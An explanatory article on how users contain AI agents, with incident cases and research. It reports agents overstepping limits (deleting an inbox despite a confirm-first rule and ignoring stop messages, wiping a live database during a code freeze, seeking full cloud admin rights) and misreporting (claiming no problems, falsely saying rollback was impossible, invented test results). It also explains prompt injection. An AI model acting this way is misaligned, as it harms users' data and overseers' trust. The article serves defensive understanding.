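# Home-made containment for AI agents: network isolation, token budget monitors and approval queues

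## What an AI agent can reach, and why users add their own limits

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can run commands, change files, send messages or call online services by itself. If asked to tidy a folder, an agent moves the files, while a chatbot only gives advice. People run agents on their own computers mostly for programming, but also for email, calendars and data analysis. Many of them do not fully trust the agent, so they limit what it can do. They might give it a copy of the files, a separate machine or an account with few rights, put it behind a firewall, cap its spending, or require approval for certain actions. These limits are user-built controls, which the person running the agent sets up from scratch or by configuring existing tools.

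Claude Code is an assistant from the AI company Anthropic that runs in the terminal, the text window where people type commands. It is strongest at programming, but according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, it can help with anything a person can do from the command line.

OpenClaw is an open-source program that users install on their own machine and talk to through chat apps such as WhatsApp or Discord. It works with models from several companies. According to TechRadar's *How to safely experiment with OpenClaw*, it browses the web, manages files, runs scripts and continues longer tasks while the user is away.

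### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. It cannot open a file or send an email, so a second program, the harness, does that. Claude Code, OpenClaw and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. The model and harness work in a loop, which OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* places at the heart of every AI agent. The harness sends the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. The model answers with a tool call, a structured request such as "read this file" or "run this command". The harness checks the call against its settings, sometimes asks the user for approval, runs it, and returns the result to the model as text. This repeats until the model produces a final message instead of a tool call.

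In an example from Anthropic's *Getting started with loops*, a user asks for a like button, and Claude reads the existing code, edits it, runs the tests and returns the result. That takes a few rounds, but a long session can take hundreds, according to *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), a study of 290 public reports of file damage and leaks.

An agent's closing message is only the model's account of the work. OpenAI notes that a software agent's main output is often the code it writes or edits on the user's machine, although every turn ends with a chat message. That message can contradict what the agent did. In one of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent erased a file and immediately afterward said that no problems had occurred.

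The harness carries out simple operations itself, such as reading, writing and searching files. For everything else the model has a shell tool, which can run any command, and the harness cannot monitor what happens there. Zhong and colleagues describe a routine build command in a project that depends on a malicious package. After the user approves the build, a script inside the package reads the user's login key and changes the command-line settings without the user or the model noticing.

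### What the agent inherits from its user

An agent on a personal computer normally runs with the privileges of the person who started it, and the operating system treats its commands as if that person had typed them. Unless someone restricts it, the agent can open every file its user can, including other projects, photographs and folders that synchronise with a cloud service.

Those files include credentials (the passwords, access keys and API tokens that programs use to identify themselves to online services). Programs routinely store them in ordinary files in the user's home folder, and OpenClaw does too. Its maintainers document where it keeps its WhatsApp login and its keys for model providers, and they warn that any process with access to the disk can read its session transcripts.

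An agent that controls a user's browser can act as the user on every site where they are logged in, so giving it the browser is much like giving it the passwords to those sites. OpenClaw's maintainers tell companies that share one agent to keep it out of personal Apple and Google accounts and personal password managers. The agent can also use the network connection to reach the internet and, usually, other devices in the same home or office.

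Finally, an agent can reach a billing account. Many users pay for model use by the token, a small unit of text, through a key that the harness stores. The same computer may also store keys to a cloud provider, which would let the agent rent servers with one command.

The damage an agent can do with a credential depends on the credential's scope, which is the set of actions that the key, token or account permits. An agent with a full administrative key holds all of those rights even when its task is to look up one number, so it poses a much larger risk than an agent whose key can only read a calendar.

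### Four kinds of harm

Users fear four things, and different controls answer them.

One is a simple mistake, where the agent attempts the right task but gets it wrong. In a case collected by Zhong and colleagues, an agent tried to delete a file named `~` but deleted the user's home folder, because the command line reads a bare tilde as shorthand for that folder.

Overreach is an action that goes beyond the task the user gave, whether or not it looks helpful. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case from inside the company. Someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and Claude tried to get a role with full administrative control of the cloud account, but a safety check stopped it.

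In a prompt injection attack, an outsider hides instructions in material that the agent reads, and the model may follow them as if the user had given them. For example, a web page could tell the agent to send off the user's keys, and the agent might do so. The attacker doesn't need access to the computer or a way to message the agent, since text in an email, a bug report or a project file is enough. OpenClaw's maintainers say that nobody has solved the problem.

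The fourth fear is that an agent stuck in a loop will keep spending money. An agent left alone overnight with a test that cannot pass may retry until morning, and every attempt is a billed call to the model. Long sessions raise the cost because, as OpenAI explains for Codex, each new message in an existing conversation includes the earlier history.

These kinds of problem overlap in practice. An injected instruction may produce what looks like overreach, and a spending loop often starts as a mistake. The useful distinction is whether an attacker is involved, because a barrier that is good enough against mistakes may still fail against someone who can study it and try again.

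### Instructions and enforced limits

The easiest control to add is an instruction in the prompt, such as "Do not touch the tax folder." The model receives it as text, along with the rest of its input, and the instruction has an effect only if the model acts on it. An enforced limit is one that software outside the model applies, so it holds whatever the model decides. If the user withdraws the agent's permission to open the tax folder, any attempt to open it fails with an error message.

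Instructions can fail in several ways. The model may overlook them; one agent said afterwards that it tends to "skip the step of checking the rules" when it concentrates on a problem, though that explanation is itself model output. Instructions can also be lost during a long session. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so harnesses replace older messages with a summary, which may leave out a rule given in the first hour. A better model doesn't solve this, because it can't follow a rule it no longer receives. Injected text can also override the user's instructions.

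The maintainers of OpenClaw call rules in the system prompt, the text that opens every session, "soft guidance only". Rule files that users write for their agents are no more binding. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) compare these files to asking the agent to promise to behave.

Claude Code's auto mode falls between the two. A second model, the classifier, reviews actions before they run, and if the user has written "don't push", it blocks attempts to publish code. The acting model cannot overrule it. But the classifier is also a model and can misjudge. It rereads the user's instruction in the conversation each time, so compaction can remove the instruction here too. Anthropic advises anyone who needs a hard guarantee to add a deny rule, a setting that the harness applies by itself.

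Even an enforced limit covers only what it describes. A filter that blocks one deletion command doesn't block other commands that can delete a file, whereas a rule attached to the file itself applies to all of them. For the same reason, security engineers prefer an allowlist, which permits only listed destinations or actions, to a list of forbidden ones, which works only if its writer foresees each danger. But an allowlist also blocks harmless things that nobody thought to include. The limit also has to be out of the agent's reach, because an agent that can edit the settings of its own harness can change the rules for the next session.

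### Preventing a harm, limiting it, reversing it

A user who worries that an agent might delete a photo archive can make the archive read-only, which prevents deletion. They can instead give the agent access to only one album, which limits the loss to that album, or keep a backup, which makes a deletion reversible.

Isolated environments mainly limit what an agent can reach. A container is an isolated environment that shares the core, or kernel, of the host's operating system. A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, which separates it more strongly from the host but takes more work to set up. In both, the agent finds only the files and credentials that the user has put inside. Anthropic's *Choose a sandbox environment* notes that two dangers remain. If the user gives the environment write access to the project folder, the agent can still ruin the project. If the environment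 permits egress (outbound network traffic), anything the agent can read can leak.

Reversing an agent's actions works well for files but badly for nearly everything else. Nobody can unsend an email, and cancelling a leaked credential stops further use but does not bring back what a thief has already copied. Zhong and colleagues designed their experimental file system around this difference. It lets the agent change files freely, holds the changes until the user has reviewed them, and interrupts only for access to sensitive places, because reading a secret cannot be undone. More generally, users can check reversible actions afterwards, so prevention matters most for actions that cannot be reversed.

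### What harnesses offer by default, and why users change it

Coding harnesses come with up to three guardrails: permission settings for the built-in file tools, filters that check shell commands against a list of patterns, and a sandbox that restricts what a running command can reach. Zhong and colleagues compared the defaults of six harnesses.

| Harness | File tools inside the project | File tools outside the project | Built-in command filter | Sandbox for commands |
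|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Asks before writing | Asks | About 150 rules | Optional |
| Codex CLI | Allows | Asks before reading, refuses writing | 120 rules | On, with fallback |
| OpenCode | Allows | Asks | 10 rules | None |
| Gemini CLI | Asks before writing | Refuses | 75 rules | Optional |
| Cursor | Allows | Allows | None | On, with fallback |
| VS Code Copilot | Asks before writing | Refuses | 122 rules | Optional |

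"With fallback" means that when a command fails inside the sandbox, the harness offers to run it again without one.

The entry for Claude Code matches what is now its Manual mode. In August 2026 Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most subscriptions, and in current versions it is the default on every plan. In auto mode, edits in the working folder go through without review and a classifier judges most other actions. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. This is a change of direction, since as recently as April 2026 Wang and colleagues found that none of 21 products relied on a model to judge whether an action fitted the user's intent. Of those products, 15 asked for approval at run time and 16 let users set boundaries such as permitted folders.

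OpenClaw's defaults restrict who can talk to the agent more than which commands it can run. According to OpenClaw's *Security*, an unknown person who messages the agent on most chat channels gets a pairing code instead of an answer. But the defaults in OpenClaw's *Exec approvals* let the agent run commands on the user's own machine without an allowlist or a prompt, and the sandbox is optional. The maintainers defend this as a deliberate choice for a personal assistant with one trusted owner. These defaults keep strangers out, but they do little to prevent harm from a mistake or from a hostile web page that the owner asks the agent to read.

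Users switch off guardrails because they get in the way. Anthropic reports that people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, a sign of approval fatigue, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the prompts. Anthropic published these figures to justify its new default, but they are hard to explain if users find the prompts valuable. Sandboxes can also block test suites and builds that need files from elsewhere. One Cursor user turned off delete protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

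Other users add their own limits because the defaults leave a good deal uncovered. Claude Code's built-in sandbox confines shell commands, but the file tools and the add-on programs that connect Claude Code to other services run outside the sandbox. Anthropic therefore tells people who turn the prompts off to run the whole program inside a container, a virtual machine or an equivalent wrapper. A sandbox around files also can't limit what a logged-in account may do or how much a key may spend, because the service behind the account or key controls that. TechRadar similarly advises newcomers to use a spare machine instead of their everyday laptop, create new accounts for the agent, use a separate key for each service, and set a spending limit wherever the provider offers one.

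## Telling the agent to ask first: the deleted inbox

On 23 February 2026, Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, posted on X that her OpenClaw agent had started deleting her email even though she had told it to confirm before acting. That written instruction was her only safeguard. Fortune (2026) described her as the most talked-about person at Meta for a day.

### The order of events

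Yue ran OpenClaw on a Mac mini and sent it messages from her phone. The same workflow had worked well for weeks on a "toy inbox". According to Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director*, the agent was already archiving old mail from other accounts when she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. She added "don't action until I tell you to".

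The screenshots that Willison (2026) describes show the agent running one shell command after another against the mailbox. A comment in one of them reads "Nuclear option: trash EVERYTHING in inbox older than Feb 15", with an exception for emails on a keep list. At 6:00 pm Yue asked what it was doing. She wrote "Do not do that" at 6:01, told it to stop and do nothing at 6:02, and wrote "STOP OPENCLAW" at 6:03. The agent carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini and killed all the processes on it.

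The size of the loss is uncertain. Goldman (2026), in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great*, reported that the agent deleted the entire inbox, but the agent itself wrote afterwards that it had trashed or archived hundreds of emails.

Yue called it a "rookie mistake." She said her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the harness replaces older messages with a summary, and that her instruction was lost as a result. The chat printed in Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* does not disprove this. When she asked the agent whether it remembered the rule, its reply began "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." But her question had repeated the rule, so the agent could have given that answer even if compaction had removed the original instruction.

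### How a long conversation loses a rule

Everything the agent reads takes up room in the context window, the limited amount of text the model can take in at once, so reading a mailbox triggers compaction far sooner than the user's typing would.

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt Yue's case to test whether her explanation was plausible. They gave an agent a mailbox of 460 emails and tools to list, read and delete them. The user asked the agent to go through the whole inbox and suggest deletions, and included the rule "don't act until I tell you to" in the same message.

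The agent listed the emails in pages of up to 25, each with its full text. The mailbox came to about 157,000 tokens, but the researchers had set compaction to start at 100,000, so the agent reached the limit before it had seen every email. Compaction replaced the whole conversation, including the user's first message, with a summary. In one session the summary described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails and left out the rule about waiting. When a scripted user then told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails. The instruction would have been harmless if the agent had still been making suggestions.

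The researchers made 20 such summaries and continued from each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going" or "Go on". Only 5 of the 20 summaries kept the rule. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions. After compaction, it deleted something in 30 of them, and in 28 of those the summary had lost the rule. Most of the sessions that lost the rule passed without a deletion, so a user could go through several of them before noticing that anything was wrong.

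This supports Yue's account but doesn't prove it. Twenty summaries is a small sample, and the agent ran on gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released in 2025, whereas OpenClaw's maintainers recommend a current flagship model.

Summaries lose rules partly because they are very short. In the wider tests by Wang and colleagues, a summary of a 100,000-token conversation was on average 182 times shorter than the original. Rules are also lost because of what the summariser tries to keep. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task, and that it needs prohibitions only to continue correctly. In the 44 real coding sessions they examined, which contained 269 user instructions, the summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build but 37% of those about what to leave alone.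 An agent can often work out what it was building by rereading its files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

The losses also add up, because each summary builds on the one before. In a programming test with three rules against cheating, Salle and colleagues found that about one rule was missing after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the models had been instructed to keep constraints in their summaries. On average, summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex lacked 2.7 of the three rules and those by Claude Opus 4.6 lacked 0.5, though the models did not compact equally often. So a better model may help after all, by writing summaries that keep the rule.

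Yue could not have discovered the problem during weeks of practice if the toy inbox never filled the context window. Anyone testing a written rule needs to use a job as long as the real one.

### Rules that the model ignores or other text overrides

A model can also break a rule that is still in its context. In the inbox experiment, the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, and the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session, it wrote its own approval-like statement and deleted an email. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and it eventually removed eight emails. The harness ran every deletion without a separate approval step, so it could not catch this. Of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, 56 involved instructions that the agent did not follow.

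A prompt injection can also override the rule, because the model receives both the rule and the emails as text. An inbox is especially exposed because anyone who knows the address can write to it. According to Tom's Hardware, readers warned Yue that a single email containing a prompt injection could have given an attacker access to all her linked services. There is no sign that this happened.

### Replit's code freeze

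A similar failure had already drawn wide attention in July 2025. Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was trying out Replit, an online service whose agent builds and runs software for its customers. The agent deleted his live database even though he had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the software. According to SFist (2025), he had also told the agent to "always show all proposed changes before implementing".

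The agent later called this a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and claimed that it had "panicked", which is weak evidence of the cause. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent also told Lemkin he could not roll the database back to an earlier state, but he managed to recover the data. A user in this position should check the backups before believing the agent.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent developing software would no longer be working on the customer's real data. It also improved its rollback system and announced a planning-only mode, in which users can work with the agent without risking the live code. These changes make the safety of code and data depend less on the agent remembering or obeying a freeze.

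### Stopping an agent that is already running

A stop message sent through the chat goes to the harness first. If the harness recognises it as a command, it can end the run without the model. Otherwise the message goes to the model as more text, and the model may not follow it, just as it may not follow a rule. The message may also arrive late, because the model receives no new text while it waits for a command to finish, and one command can delete hundreds of emails in a loop.

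OpenClaw already had a built-in stop word when Yue needed it. Commenters told her that a plain "stop" would have worked, but all her messages were longer. According to the release notes from OpenClaw (2026), a version numbered for the day after her post also accepts "stop openclaw" and "please stop", allows exclamation marks, and treats the exact words "do not do that" as a command to stop. Two of Yue's messages would now match. The phrase must still be the whole message, which keeps a request like "stop the weekly newsletter" from ending a job, but a frightened user who adds a few words may still fail to stop the agent. A stop button avoids the problem of wording, and OpenClaw's *Release and CI* describes one in the browser interface that stays usable while the agent works.

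Ending the process is stronger because it removes the harness, without which the model's output can't turn into new actions. Closing the chat app doesn't end the process, because OpenClaw's recommended installation runs it as a background service. The user has to stop that service with the command `openclaw gateway stop` or the computer's own tools. Even then, some interrupted tasks can resume after a restart under OpenClaw's *v2026.9.2* (2026).

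The user can also revoke the agent's access at the service it is using. If Yue had revoked the agent's login with her mail provider, the provider would have refused its requests once the change took effect, whatever the agent did and even if she couldn't reach the Mac mini. But the agent would have kept running, with access to any other accounts she had given it. In an emergency, it makes sense to start with whichever is faster, stopping the agent or revoking its access, and then do the other.

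Ending the agent's process remotely and quickly withdrawing its access both need preparation. For the first, the user needs a way to log in to the computer from a phone without going through the agent, and the stop command saved somewhere easy to find. Switching the computer off also works if it is within reach. For the second, the user needs a separate credential for the agent at each service, so that cancelling it does not lock out their own devices, and a bookmark to the page where they can cancel it. Both are worth trying on a harmless task first.

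Even a well-prepared user has to notice the problem before acting. Yue's screenshots cover three minutes of messages, during which the agent kept issuing commands. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites Yue's case as a sign that human intervention may come too late once an agent is running. Stopping the agent quickly limits the loss but doesn't prevent the first deletions.

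### What written rules are good for

Written rules are still worth having because they are easy to add and work most of the time. In the inbox experiment, the agent deleted nothing while the original rule was in its context, and repeating the rule after compaction reduced the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. In the real coding sessions, the next compaction preserved about four in five of the users' instructions. Rules can also express things that a permission setting can't, such as "keep anything that looks like a personal letter". A written rule may be enough for ordinary mistakes that the user can undo.

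More explicit wording makes a rule a little more likely to survive compaction. In one set-up Wang and colleagues tested, the summaries kept 24% of plainly worded rules. Adding "This is an important constraint" raised this to 38%, and adding "For the rest of this session" raised it to 36%, but using both did no better than the first alone. Repeating a rule also helped, with most of the gain in the first ten repetitions. The rule's position mattered more: in the same set-up, summaries kept 36% of rules from the start of the conversation and 80% of those from the user's last message before compaction.

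A better approach is to store the rule outside the conversation and supply it again after each compaction. Yue's agent did something like this after the deletions, when it wrote her rule into MEMORY.md, a file whose contents survive compaction. The researchers automated the idea with a small model that collects lasting rules from the user's messages and attaches the list to each new summary. This preserved more than 90% of the rules, and the agent's model then chose the permitted action in 93% to 96% of multiple-choice test questions. However, the 13 sessions with deletions are a better guide to what can happen in a mailbox.

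Users can also divide a large job into sessions too short to trigger compaction, for example one month of mail at a time, and give the rule at the start of each. An agent that only has to suggest deletions doesn't need a delete tool. Without one, Yue's agent could still have forgotten the rule and made bad suggestions, but it couldn't have deleted any mail.

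## Giving the agent a copy of the files: the loss of 48,218 originals

An agent that works on a copy of the files can make mistakes without much harm, provided the copy is separate from the originals. In September 2026, a developer's test copy was not separate, and Claude Code deleted 48,218 files from the live project in under two minutes while rebuilding the copy.

The developer posted this account on Reddit, where it drew more than 1,400 replies in five days. He has since deleted it. The press reports are based on that post, so the figures come from him.

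### A mirror with links to the live files

The developer, whom the agent addressed as Craig, gave Claude Code eleven repair jobs on his software for analysing historical stock-options data. According to TechRadar's *'I broke something'*, he told the agent to copy the relevant files, work on the copies, test the repairs and leave the originals alone. Ten jobs went smoothly. The eleventh involved rebuilding the "mirror", a copy of the project that he used for testing.

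The old mirror contained 7,332 ordinary files and 614 junctions. A junction is a Windows folder link that redirects programs to another folder on the same computer. Developers use junctions to avoid duplicating large folders. If `mirror\data` is a junction to `live\data`, a program that opens `mirror\data` sees the live files as if they were in the mirror, and deleting one there deletes the live file. Removing the junction itself leaves the live files intact, so a safe cleanup removes it without opening it.

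The project already had a script for building the mirror, but it could not refresh an existing one. The agent therefore wrote its own cleanup script, according to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*. The script had a safeguard against following links, but it failed. TechRadar writes that it protected the junction folders but not the folders nested below them. According to Centrum.cz's *AI dostala přístup k počítači*, it looked for symbolic links, and a junction is a different kind of link. Either way, the script went through the junctions and kept deleting in the folders they pointed to.

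It removed 55,550 files in 103 seconds, but should have removed only the 7,332 in the old mirror. At about 540 files a second, the deletion was too fast for Craig to realistically stop by hand. The agent itself noticed the damage and wrote, "Craig — stop and read this. I broke something."

This failure differed from the one in Summer Yue's inbox. The agent's script included a safeguard to protect the originals, but the safeguard had a bug. Nothing suggests that the agent had lost or ignored the instruction to leave the originals alone, so remembering it better would not have saved the files.

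### Why the local Git history did not help

Craig's project was under Git, a version control system that records versions of a project, called commits, so that a developer can return to an earlier one. Git normally keeps this history in an ordinary folder named `.git` inside the project. Many people treat the history as a backup, but the cleanup script could delete it too.

The script removed three parts of that folder: `objects`, which holds the contents of the recorded files; `refs`, which holds the names of the branches (parallel lines of work) and the commit each one points to; and `logs`, which records where the branches pointed before. The index, Git's list of the files for the next commit, survived and still listed 7,221 paths. It contains only names and references to the contents in `objects`, so Git could list the files but no longer restore them.

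Zhong and colleagues describe this as a general weakness of using version control to protect against agents, which can delete or overwrite `.git` like any other folder. A second copy of the history inside the same repository has the same weakness. In *How I recovered code that Claude lost*, the blogger buildersitch describes an agent that rewrote a repository's history and left 7 commits where there should have been about 32. The agent also rewrote the backup branch, because the operation covered the whole repository.

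A remote repository is a copy of the history on another computer, often at a hosting service such as GitHub. The developer sends (or "pushes") new commits to it. In an archived copy of his post, which TechRadar quotes, Craig admitted that he "was not properly using GitHub or another method for immediate corrections". Most of the Reddit commenters blamed him for this. If he had pushed regularly, he could have recovered everything up to the last push.

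He might still have lost a great deal. The index listed 7,221 paths, but 48,218 live files disappeared. Some of the lost files may have belonged to Git itself, but the gap suggests that Git had never tracked much of the project. Developers often tell Git to ignore large data files and files containing passwords, and a push does not send those. An agent may also be able to damage the remote copy if it can use the developer's login and the hosting service lets it rewrite history. Services such as GitHub let the owner forbid such rewriting on chosen branches.

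Commenters suggested file recovery software and Shadow Copy, a Windows feature that keeps earlier versions of files, but DonanımHaber's *Yapay zeka, bir geliştiricinin tüm çalışmasını sildi* found no firm information on how much Craig recovered.

### A deletion check that erased a home directory

A month earlier, the developer Sebastien Guillemot had lost his home directory, about 700 GB of data, while an agent was testing a safeguard against that kind of accident. This account also comes from the user himself, but he published it under his name, and Campbell (2026) reposted his first message, which included a picture of the terminal output.

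Guillemot's agents were filling his disk with gigabytes of files in `/tmp`, the folder for temporary data. As Guillemot explained in *Bad news* (2026), he asked Claude Fable, an Anthropic model, to give each agent its own part of `/tmp` and to clear it automatically. Fable pointed out that an agent left open for a week could lose files it was still using, and wrote a script to detect active agents. Guillemot replied that the script felt over-complicated. Without being asked, Fable then started a critical review of its own design. The review twice set off an Anthropic safety classifier, which moved the session to Opus 5 and then to Opus 4.8.

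Opus 4.8 noticed that a link inside `/tmp` could lead a cleanup to files elsewhere, a problem that later affected Craig. It wrote a deletion script meant to work only inside `/tmp`, then tried it on the home directory to prove that it would reject any other location.

Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports that the check correctly identified the home directory as a dangerous target. But a test normally removes its leftovers at the end, and this one used the same variable (a name that stands for a value, here a folder's location) for the folder under test and the folder to clean up. If a script sets `target` to the home directory for the test and never changes it back, a last line that says "delete `target`" deletes the home directory. That last line apparently did not go through the check. Guillemot's summary is that the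 script "didn't work".

He stopped the process too late. The deletion left only `/tmp` untouched, still full of the files he had wanted to remove. Many of his projects were on GitHub, and parts of the rest survived in local Git data, session logs, extra working copies and elsewhere on the disk. Codex pieced these together, and Guillemot recovered most of his data. According to Tom's Hardware, he had no daily backup.

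Tom's Hardware suggests that the move to a weaker model contributed, since Fable might have noticed the clash. This is a guess, and stronger models have made similar mistakes. In another case from August, the newer Opus 5 mistook the user's home directory for a temporary backup and wiped it, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup*.

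A deletion check can be tested by having the script print the files it would remove instead of deleting them. If the test has to delete files, they should be dummy files under an account or on a machine that contains nothing else.

### What 290 reports show about file damage

The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues collected date from February 2024 to March 2026, so both of these cases are too recent to be among them. They excluded duplicates and cases in which the user had explicitly asked for the destructive action. Of the 290 reports, 205 came from GitHub issues, where users report software problems, 31 from social media, 25 from product forums, 18 from blog posts and 11 from the US government's National Vulnerability Database. The reports cover 13 harnesses, most often Claude Code (97 reports) and Codex (61).

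They sorted the 290 reports into 158 incidents (confirmed harm), 49 exploits (someone demonstrated a way to attack) and 83 weaknesses (flaws without a demonstrated impact). They labelled 100 reports by hand, had an agent label all of them, and reviewed its output.

Among the incidents and exploits, 44% involved overwriting or otherwise changing files, 39% involved deletion and 17% involved leaked secrets. In 42%, the harm extended beyond the project, to system files (15%), the user's other files (14%) and secrets (13%). Giving the agent a copy of the project folder would not have prevented that harm if the agent could still reach the rest of the computer.

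Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable (23% total loss and 17% partial loss). Total losses included personal data without a backup, and partial losses included work that the user had not yet committed to Git. Another 29% of cases took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to repair, often with one Git command. So local version control deals with many everyday accidents, as long as the agent leaves `.git` intact.

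Craig's agent was unusual in reporting the damage. In 68% of the cases where the reaction was known, agents carried on as if nothing had happened, and in another 11% they gave a false account, such as invented test results. Most users noticed immediately, but 10% found out later and 8% never did. If a user discovers a deletion after a month, a backup that keeps only last night's state will no longer contain the deleted files.

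The researchers also sorted the causes by who or what contributed, and one report could have several.

| Where the cause lay | Reports | Main causes |
|---|---|---|
| Harness | 218 | Guardrails that failed (147); fixed rules that were too loose or too strict for the task (130) |
| Model | 168 | Wrong action (130); instructions not followed (56); prompt injection (21) |
| User | 105 | Approving everything automatically (80); approval requests that did not show the effect (31) |

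The three totals add up to 491, so the average report had about 1.7 kinds of contributor. Craig's case would probably count under at least two, since the model wrote a faulty script and the harness ran it without limiting where it could delete files. The harness total is high partly because the researchers think a harness should catch a model's mistakes, and someone who blames the model for every wrong command would count differently.

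The study is much better evidence of how file damage happens than of how often it happens. Its percentages don't measure the risk per session, because people report disasters but rarely report uneventful sessions, and a popular harness with a public issue tracker will collect more reports than an obscure one.

### What makes a copy a real boundary

A safe copy has no route back to the originals. Some copying programs copy the contents of a linked folder, but others copy only the link, which still points to the original. The user therefore has to choose to copy the contents, and search the finished copy for remaining links before the agent starts. A copied settings file can also lead back to the originals. If it still contains the address and password of the live database, a test run in the copy can change live data.

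A Git worktree is a partial copy, a second working folder attached to the same repository. It keeps an agent's edits apart from the user's, but both folders share one history, so damage to that history affects both. A separate clone avoids this because it has its own `.git` folder.

The second requirement is that the agent has no permission to change the originals, in case the search misses a link. Craig's agent could delete the live files because it ran with his privileges. If it had run under a separate user account without write access to the live project, the same script would have received error messages when it tried to delete files through the junctions. Marking files as read-only is weaker protection. On Linux and macOS, the right to delete a file depends on the folder that contains it, and an agent that runs as the owner of the files can change their permissions.

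The user can also run the agent in a container or virtual machine that holds only the copy, so links to the live project do not work.

The last measure is a backup that the agent cannot reach, for whatever the other two miss. In October 2026, Zac, who sells mortgages in the United States, left Claude Code running overnight with its permission prompts switched off. According to Lautier, in *Claude Code vide le disque C d'un utilisateur, son NAS le sauve*, the agent wrote a command incorrectly and emptied the entire C: drive. Zac recovered 98% of his files from a separate storage device on his network, which copied the whole computer every evening.

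Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, replied that auto mode would almost certainly have blocked the command. That may be right, but the backup worked without anyone having to recognise a bad command.

A backup device is safest when it fetches the files itself, because the agent's computer then needs no write access to it. If the device is mounted as an ordinary network drive, the agent can delete the backup along with everything else. A backup on the same volume as the data offers little protection for the same reason. A folder that syncs with a cloud service is also a poor substitute, because it normally syncs deletions too. Several of the reports that Zhong and colleagues cite involve the loss of data outside the project, including documents in iCloud.

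Snapshots are quicker to make and restore. A snapshot preserves the state of a disk or folder at one moment and stores only what changes afterwards, so users can take one before every session. But restoring a whole disk also discards any work the user has done since the snapshot, and a snapshot of one folder protects only that folder. Snapshots are usually kept on the same disk and can be lost with it.

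Any backup also needs an occasional check. In *Show HN*, a post on the forum Hacker News, rikk3rt reported that Claude Code had deleted real folders of notes through a link it had not noticed, and that the backup had accidentally not run for a month. He recovered the notes from Claude Code's session logs, which contain the text of files that the agent has read or written. Willison (2026) used his own session logs to recover a program after his computer crashed. However, the logs don't cover files that the agent never read or wrote, and a commenter on rikk3rt's post noted that Claude Code deletes the logs after 30 days by default.

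### Holding changes back until the user accepts them

A full copy takes up space, and the user has to transfer the good changes back to the originals. YoloFS, an experimental Linux file system designed by Zhong and colleagues, avoids both problems. The agent works with what look like the real files anywhere on the computer, but its changes stay in a separate store until the user commits them, which applies them to the real files.

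When the agent opens a file to change it, YoloFS copies that one file into the store and directs the agent to the copy. When the agent deletes a file, YoloFS marks it as absent in the agent's view, but the original stays on the disk. When the agent renames a file, YoloFS copies nothing and only records that the new name refers to the old contents. At the end of the session, the user sees a list of files the agent added, changed, deleted or renamed, and commits the changes or discards them all. The agent cannot commit its own changes, because YoloFS rejects commit requests from any program running inside the agent's view.

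YoloFS also takes a snapshot after every command and shows the agent which files changed. If a command does something unexpected, the agent can return to the previous snapshot and try another way. When a program tries to open a file in a sensitive location, YoloFS pauses the program and asks the user first, naming the file and the program trying to open it. The user's answer can become a rule for that file or folder that applies to all later commands, and only the user can change the rules.

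In their first test, the researchers gave agents 11 tasks in which a routine command did hidden damage, and did not tell them to look out for it. One command meant to check code for errors also deleted source files, and another deleted the source code after packaging it. Some commands were short, readable scripts, while others were compiled programs whose code the agent could not read directly.

Claude Code without YoloFS let the damage happen in 10 of the 11 tasks and asked the user in the other. Copilot did the same but asked in a different task. Gemini let it happen in nine and failed to run the command in two. Codex's sandbox stopped the commands. Codex then asked for permission to run them outside the sandbox but could not tell the user what they would do.

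With YoloFS, the original files survived in all 11 tasks. In eight, Claude Code saw the list of changes, recognised a problem and undid them itself. In the other three, it accepted the damage as part of the job. For example, it noticed that a deployment script had deleted the source folder but took this for normal behaviour. The changes still needed the user's approval, so a user who read the list could have rejected them. The test did not measure whether real users would. The projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, which made a missing file easy to spot.

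The second test checked whether this protection interfered with ordinary work. It consisted of 112 simple tasks, such as copying, deleting or searching files. Some of the files were inside the project, some were outside it and some were reached through symbolic links. A program answered the permission prompts in place of a user, always choosing to allow the action and not be asked again.

| Set-up | Tasks completed | User interactions per task | Tool calls per task |
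|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 | 1.1 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Codex | 100% | 0.4 | 1.8 |
| Copilot | 96% | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemini | 75% | 2.2 | 2.9 |

YoloFS more than halved the number of interruptions for Claude Code, although Codex had equally few. It never interrupted the user for work inside the project. It prompted the user in most tasks that reached outside the project, including those that went through a link, as Craig's damaging cleanup did. The delay was also small. In a trial with the Linux kernel source code, committing more than 100,000 files added 3.5 seconds.

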